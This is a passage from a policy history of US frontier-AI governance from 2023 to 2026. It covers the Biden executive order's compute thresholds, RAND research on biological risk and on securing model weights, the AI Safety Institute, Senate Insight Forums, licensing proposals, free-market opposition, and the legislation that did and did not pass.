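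The order's two main figures are consistent with each other, though. A cluster at the reporting limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, could train a model to the 10²⁶ threshold in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40 percent of the maximum, which is closer to real training runs, it would take about a month. Alstott's 10,000 chips, if they were H100s, would need 116 days at full speed and most of a year in practice. Under his rule, the government would therefore have had warning of much slower projects. Under the order, the owner of 50,000 H100s did not have to report the cluster, but still had to report any model trained on it with more than 10²⁶ operations.

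Cruz also overstated the order's reach when he wrote that it let officials monitor "all companies" developing or considering an AI model. The reporting duties applied only to dual-use foundation models, which the order defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, the compute thresholds determined which models had to be reported, and in 2023 they covered a handful of companies at most.

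### Research on biological attacks and model weights

Alstott had told the senators that existing AI models could help non-state groups conceive, design and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. RAND was testing a version of that claim at the time. In its study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, small teams played attackers and spent several weeks planning an operation. Some teams had only the internet, while others could also use a large language model. Experts then scored how workable the plans were.

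An interim report in October 2023 concluded that language models could assist in planning an attack. The final report, in January 2024, found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a model and those of teams with only internet search. That undercuts Alstott's testimony about the models of 2023, because a model doesn't make an attack easier if it adds nothing to a search engine. The experiment can't settle his forecast that stronger models would steadily lower the barriers, because it tested only 2023 models.

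RAND's work on the theft of model weights has lasted better. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (interim version 2023, full version 2024), identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimates which attackers could use each, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state agencies. It uses this analysis to define five security levels, each with a preliminary set of defences. A company can use the levels to work out which defences it would need against a given attacker, which the executive order did not require anyone to do.

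In July 2026 RAND extended the scheme to the techniques and know-how behind the models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) counted 44 forms of attack and again set out five levels. This knowledge is harder to guard than model weights because an employee can give away a secret in a short conversation or a few lines of code. The main defence is to let very few people know any complete secret. At the top two levels this could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work, which would make ordinary research difficult.

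### The AI Safety Institute

The executive order gave the Commerce Department and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), duties that included writing guidelines for red-team tests within 270 days. Two days after the signing, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that NIST would set up an AI Safety Institute, which the order does not mention, to help carry out these duties. The institute would develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, provide places for researchers to evaluate new risks, and work with its British counterpart.

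This covered the technical half of the job Alstott had described to the Senate. The institute could test a model if the developer agreed, but it had no authority to demand access or delay a release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the institute examine their major new models before and after release.

NIST also said it would draw on outside expertise. On 2 November 2023, its officials told staff of the House Science Committee that they intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups. A spokesperson for Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, said there was no apparent competition or public notice. Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that RAND was one of the groups, according to two unnamed people with knowledge of the plan. RAND didn't answer questions about a partnership.

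In December committee members of both parties wrote to NIST to object, asking how the institute would choose and fund outside organisations and questioning the quality of the research it might fund. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) quotes the letter, in which they complained of work that couldn't be reproduced, evaluation methods that didn't measure what they were supposed to, and claims that had not passed academic peer review. They did not name RAND in the text, but a footnote gave the interim biology report as an example. RAND's spokeswoman, Erin Dick, replied that the committee had misrepresented the think tank's work. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

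The members objected to the grants, not to the institute. On 22 February 2024, three signatories of the December letter, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, joined colleagues in asking appropriators for an extra $10 million to establish the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Four senators had made the same request in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Three of the four, Todd Young, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, had hosted Horizon fellows, but this is not evidence that a fellow wrote their letter.

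Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that March. In July the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computing, added support for the institute as part of $13.8 million for the Commerce and Energy departments (Nihill and Alder, 2024, *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*). These sums were small for an office meant to evaluate the products of companies that spent billions.

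Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the institute's director and Elham Tabassi of NIST as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership at U.S. AI*. In April 2024 she added Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. Christiano had served with Matheny on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the company's directors. His appointment put someone who had long worked on catastrophic risk in charge of the institute's tests, and arguably mattered more to its direction than a research grant to RAND would have.

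### The National Security Memorandum

The order also directed White House officials to prepare a National Security Memorandum on AI, a presidential directive to the security agencies that would cover military and intelligence uses of AI and the threat from adversaries' systems. Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. It went further than the order required by giving the AI Safety Institute a central role.

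The institute became the government's main contact with AI companies for testing, which still required their consent. It had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, checking whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they could act maliciously on their own. It also had to write guidance for developers on testing for and managing such risks. Other agencies took the classified work, with the Energy Department responsible for nuclear risks and the National Security Agency for cyber threats.

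No think tank has a documented role in drafting the memorandum comparable to RAND's in the order. Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, was by then the White House's special adviser on AI, but he was acting as a government official.

### After the revocation

President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended its reporting requirements. The AI Safety Institute survived, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It continued to test models by agreement. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

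The Trump administration had come to office criticising Biden's safety efforts and the idea of licensing. Fortune (2026) reported in May that worries about national security were pushing the administration towards oversight of its own. Trump postponed an order that month, saying it might make the United States lose its lead, then signed Executive Order 14409 in June. It asks companies to submit new models to the government up to 30 days before release, according to KNKX's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026). Biden's order had required companies to report their own test results but had not given officials access to models before release.

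An earlier version of the order provided for a 90-day review, which industry rejected, according to The CyberWire's *Caveat 6.11.26* (2026). Trump also signed a new national security memorandum on AI that month. *Trump's New AI Policies* (Fedasiuk and Parcover, 2026) describes the order and memorandum together as a reversal after months of resisting federal oversight.

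## Congress, new advocacy groups and free-market opponents

The executive order gave nobody the power to hold back an unsafe model, and creating that power would take an act of Congress. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an outline for such a law. Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to build advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants. The law firm Crowell & Moring highlighted that the outline would also let people harmed by AI sue the company responsible, and would stop AI companies from invoking Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post.

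CSET welcomed the framework and recalled that its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (2023) endorsed a similar licensing regime, with tiers. Encode Justice is a youth advocacy group. The Future of Life Institute had organised that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Most of the institute's money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million in 2021.

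Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, according to Inside Global Tech (2023). He and Hawley never introduced one in that Congress.

### The Insight Forums

Majority Leader Chuck Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were inadequate for AI. Between September and December 2023, he and Senators Rounds, Heinrich and Young held nine private "Insight Forums", in which more than 150 experts debated while the senators moderated. Participants could submit written statements of up to five pages, which Schumer's office published.

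Few senators besides the hosts attended the sessions closest to frontier AI. In *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Miller (2023) counted two at the eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", and five at the ninth, on national security. Schumer opened the eighth by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

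CSET, CNAS and CSIS all had people at these two sessions. RAND and IAPS are not on the attendance list for any of the nine forums. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which opposed licensing, attended three forums, and the libertarian Cato Institute attended one.

The most sweeping requests came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that considers human extinction the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI with current methods. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) called for an office that could license frontier development, a registry of advanced chips and more money to enforce export controls. It suggested that, until that office existed, the new AI Safety Institute could be given power to halt development in a national security emergency.

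In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang (2023) of CSET argued that the United States could not judge how far to slow down for safety without knowing how fast China was moving. They estimated that fewer than 100 Americans were qualified to track Chinese science from Chinese sources, compared with some 100,000 people in China monitoring foreign technology. They wanted a national centre to track Chinese science from public material, which Hannas had proposed in 2020 with Tarun Chhabra, who later helped design the chip controls. They also disputed the argument, in a recent article co-written by their CSET colleague Helen Toner, that America's lead left room for caution.

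On national security, the think tanks mostly wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. In *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, Allen asked on behalf of CSIS for shared computing infrastructure, dedicated programmes for a few important uses, looser budget rules and better careers for technical staff. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and CNAS adjunct, wanted bigger military investments in AI along with rigorous testing. *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023) also proposed talks with China to prevent a race to deploy untested systems. Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder of CNAS, planned to ask for common digital infrastructure, according to Axios (2023).

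None of this resembles the campaign for licensing that critics attributed to the Open Philanthropy network. CNAS had concentrated on frontier models in July, when its *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023) recommended risk assessments before release and discussed the role of regulators. The forum's topic and the choice of speakers partly explain the change, since Shanahan and Flournoy had made their careers in defence.

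The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt founded and funds, had the best access of any think tank. Schmidt and its president, Ylli Bajraktari, each attended two forums. They had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and both repeated its call for $32 billion for non-defence AI research. In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, Bajraktari favoured regulating AI through existing agencies for now and possibly through a central authority later. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, Schmidt wanted capability thresholds at which developers would "stop and consider" what to do. He disclosed in the same statement that he had invested in many AI companies.

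### What the roadmap kept

The four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in a roadmap in May 2024. It offered suggestions to Senate committees and had no legal force.

| Request | Made by | Roadmap's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion for non-defence AI research | Bajraktari, Schmidt | At least $32 billion a year, as soon as possible | Adopted |
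| Public computing resource for researchers | Bajraktari | Pass the CREATE AI Act and fund it | Adopted |
| More money for export enforcement | Bourgon | Fund staff and software at the Bureau of Industry and Security | Adopted |
| Better careers for military AI specialists | Allen | Develop training and career pathways | Adopted |
| National centre to track rivals' AI | Hannas and Chang | Consider a bill to bolster monitoring by intelligence agencies | Softened |
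| Capability thresholds that trigger a stop | Schmidt | Consider rules based on capabilities; no thresholds set | Softened |
| Talks with China on military AI | Shanahan | Agreements with allies and partners only | Left out |
| Registry of advanced chips | Bourgon | Study whether security mechanisms on chips are feasible | Left out |
| Licences, and power to halt development | Bourgon | Companies should test models and withhold those that fail industry standards | Left out |

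Requests for funding fared much better than requests for binding rules. After the eighth forum, Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against a race to the bottom by unscrupulous companies. But five months later, the working group asked committees to work out when requiring a test before release would be justified.

Its suggestion about security mechanisms on chips matches the proposal CNAS had published that January, though the roadmap cites no source for it. The senators did credit the commission by name for the $32 billion. They also recommended recruiting AI talent through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, two months before Senator Cruz opened his inquiry into agencies' use of it.

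### Three newcomers

Gladstone AI, a small company that trained government staff in AI, received a $250,000 contract from the State Department in late 2022 to assess the security risks of advanced AI. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, and their co-author Mark Beall interviewed more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and employees of leading AI companies. In their March 2024 report, the three warned that advanced AI could, in the worst case, pose "an extinction-level threat to the human species".

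"An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI", which the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, recommended a new federal agency, licences for training and releasing models above set levels of compute, and a ban on training models above a higher level. TIME reported that the report also recommended that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison terms for offenders. A notice on the first page said that the contents did not reflect the views of the department or the government. Gregory Allen of CSIS told TIME that the US government was extremely unlikely to adopt the training ban.

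The interviews are useful evidence of the worries that some people inside the companies shared in confidence, but they can't establish how common those worries were, because Gladstone did not draw a representative sample. No part of the proposed licensing system has become law. Gladstone published a second report in April 2025, on the risk that spies or saboteurs would penetrate a government project to build superintelligence.

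The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group founded in 2023, wrote an entire bill. Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers and a longtime donor to work on AI risk, was an important backer of the group. The group also supported the chip restrictions, praising the revised rules in its *Comment on the Revised 2023 AI Hardware Export Controls* (2024).

Its model Responsible Advanced AI Act, released in April 2024, sorted AI systems into four levels of concern:

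- Low concern, initially anything trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, carried almost no duties.
- Medium concern began at 10²⁴. Developers had to register their training plans and report test results.
- High concern began at 10²⁶, the executive order's reporting threshold. Developers needed a permit from a new agency.
- Extremely high concern covered systems more dangerous still.

The agency could revise the thresholds, and makers of narrow tools such as fraud detectors could use a fast-track exemption. The bill also required owners to report large stocks of AI chips. Developers would be liable for the gravest harms even if nobody could prove negligence. In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, stop training and secure the hardware. The head of the agency could also do this alone, but for a shorter time.

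The lower threshold would have covered much more than the biggest companies' secret projects. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3, released the same month, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which required about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta would have had to register it but would not have needed a permit.

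No member of Congress introduced the bill. The Center for AI Policy ran short of money and shut down in 2025.

Americans for Responsible Innovation made more modest demands and lasted longer. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend launched it in early 2024. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. It wanted Congress to fund NIST and export enforcement, and to make the AI Safety Institute permanent by law. In October 2024 it and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organised a letter supporting the institute. More than 60 companies and groups signed, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Because the group was asking for a voluntary testing body, it could recruit companies that a licensing bill might have driven away.

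The group was still active in 2026. By then, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, had set up Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026.

### The case against licensing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was among the most prolific opponents. In *Statement for the Record on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he credited America's lead in digital technology to the "freedom to innovate by default" that Congress and the Clinton administration had granted in the 1990s. He wanted regulators to apply existing law first and add new mandates only where it fell short. Jennifer Huddleston of Cato argued similarly that fraud and discrimination in lending or hiring are illegal whether or not they involve AI.

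The argument for relying on existing law is persuasive for harms that courts can remedy afterwards. Bourgon's reply concerned harms that courts can't remedy, such as a loss of control over AI or an engineered pandemic. Existing law also gave no agency clear authority to inspect a frontier model before release, so the White House had resorted to the Defense Production Act to obtain test results. The two sides disagreed more about whether such catastrophes were likely enough to plan for than about how far the law reached.

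In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, ITIF's Hodan Omaar (2023) compared talk of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but she accepted that policymakers couldn't know which experts were right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define artificial general intelligence, test for it and prepare a plan in case somebody built it. The roadmap took up a little of this, asking committees to define the term and assess its likelihood. One weakness of the collider comparison is that physicists could rule out disaster with a well-tested theory, and nobody at the forum claimed to have one for AI.

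Opponents also shared Deborah Raji's worry that licensing would entrench the largest companies, and supporters again replied that tiers would spare small developers. According to Miller, participants at the eighth forum quickly dismissed the suggestion that fear of AI was a cover for regulatory capture, but their dismissal is weak evidence because OpenAI and Anthropic both attended. Meta and IBM, two of the largest companies in the field, opposed the rules, which is better evidence that the rules were not simply a plot by incumbents.

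Thierer objected to compute thresholds on the general principle that policy should judge what a system does, not its inputs or design. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, similarly wanted government to regulate people's conduct with AI rather than the models themselves. A small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a huge one that writes marketing copy. Scharre's forecast for CNAS had already suggested that any fixed threshold would go out of date. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best answer in a 2024 paper. They conceded that compute is a crude measure of risk, but pointed out that a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. They proposed using compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then using tests of those models to decide what to do next. The working group reached a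 similar position, recommending rules based on capabilities, with "proxy metrics" where tests fall short. The Center for AI Policy's bill was more vulnerable to the objection because at first compute alone could determine whether a developer needed a permit.

The last argument concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers can't monitor users or withdraw copies, so a rule that holds them responsible for later misuse could stop them from publishing models at all. Ball made this case against California's SB 1047, a state bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the Center for AI Policy's proposal the most authoritarian technology bill he had ever read. The inability to withdraw copies is also the reason for caution about open models. Schmidt warned that a skilled attacker could easily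 strip out a model's safeguards, and he estimated that cheaper, often open models were only 18 months to two years behind the frontier. The Commerce Department took a middle position in July 2024. It found too little evidence to restrict open weights but advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

These organisations have interested donors as well. Google has listed R Street, Cato, Mercatus and ITIF among the groups it supports, though it also lists CNAS and CSIS. ITIF takes money from other large technology companies too. Charles Koch, the libertarian industrialist, co-founded Cato and has long financed Mercatus. The Abundance Institute, which opened in 2024, grew out of a Utah State University centre that Koch money had helped to establish, and Chilson came from Koch's philanthropic network. A technology company has a more direct stake in avoiding regulation than a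 foundation has in promoting it. But Thierer had championed "permissionless innovation" for a decade, so R Street's donors may have backed someone who already agreed with them, as Open Philanthropy may have done. People on both sides moved from think tanks into government. Ball later worked in the Trump White House, where he helped to write its 2025 AI plan.

### The lobbying turns

In February 2024 Politico reported that groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI had begun to lobby Congress directly. It named the Center for AI Policy and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had funded. By May it was describing a stronger countercampaign, led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller start-ups and Koch. Its members presented AI as a business opportunity and warned that strict safety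 rules would hand America's lead to China.

Politico credited this campaign with persuading important lawmakers to tone down their warnings. One was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, who had written in January 2023 that AI "freaks me out" and had called for regulation. By the spring of 2024 he was co-chairing the House AI task force and wanted to know exactly what harm a law on frontier models would prevent. He told Politico that being scared was not enough and that he "would need something beyond that to do legislation." His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, who had been talking with IBM and its allies for months, called licensing "the wrong path" and thought colleagues had become more realistic.

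The meetings show access, but the timing makes it less clear that a campaign changed Congress's mind. Schumer was already calling comprehensive bipartisan legislation "exceedingly ambitious" in December 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that Rounds spoke that month of only "five or six" bills. Advocates could have answered Lieu's stated objection with evidence, but RAND's finding in January that chatbots gave would-be bioweapon planners no measurable help had made that harder.

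### What Congress had passed by December 2024

Congress ended 2024 without passing a law that required frontier developers to obtain a licence, test their models or report the results. It gave the AI Safety Institute some money, but bills to make the institute permanent passed committee and never reached a final vote. The CREATE AI Act also stalled, and Congress did not provide the proposed $32 billion a year for AI.

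Export bills got a little further. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes two. The Remote Access Security Act, aimed at Chinese companies that rent restricted chips through the cloud, passed the House in September but not the Senate. The ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI models themselves, got no floor vote in either chamber.

On 17 December the House task force published 89 recommendations, favouring gradual regulation by existing agencies over a new licensing body. Two days later Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department that could block the release of dangerous frontier models. Romney was about to retire, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January.

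The annual defence act, which Biden signed on 23 December, contained AI provisions, mostly about the Pentagon's use of the technology. One declared that AI must not weaken the principle that a human must carry out any presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Lieu had introduced a bill with the same aim in 2023.
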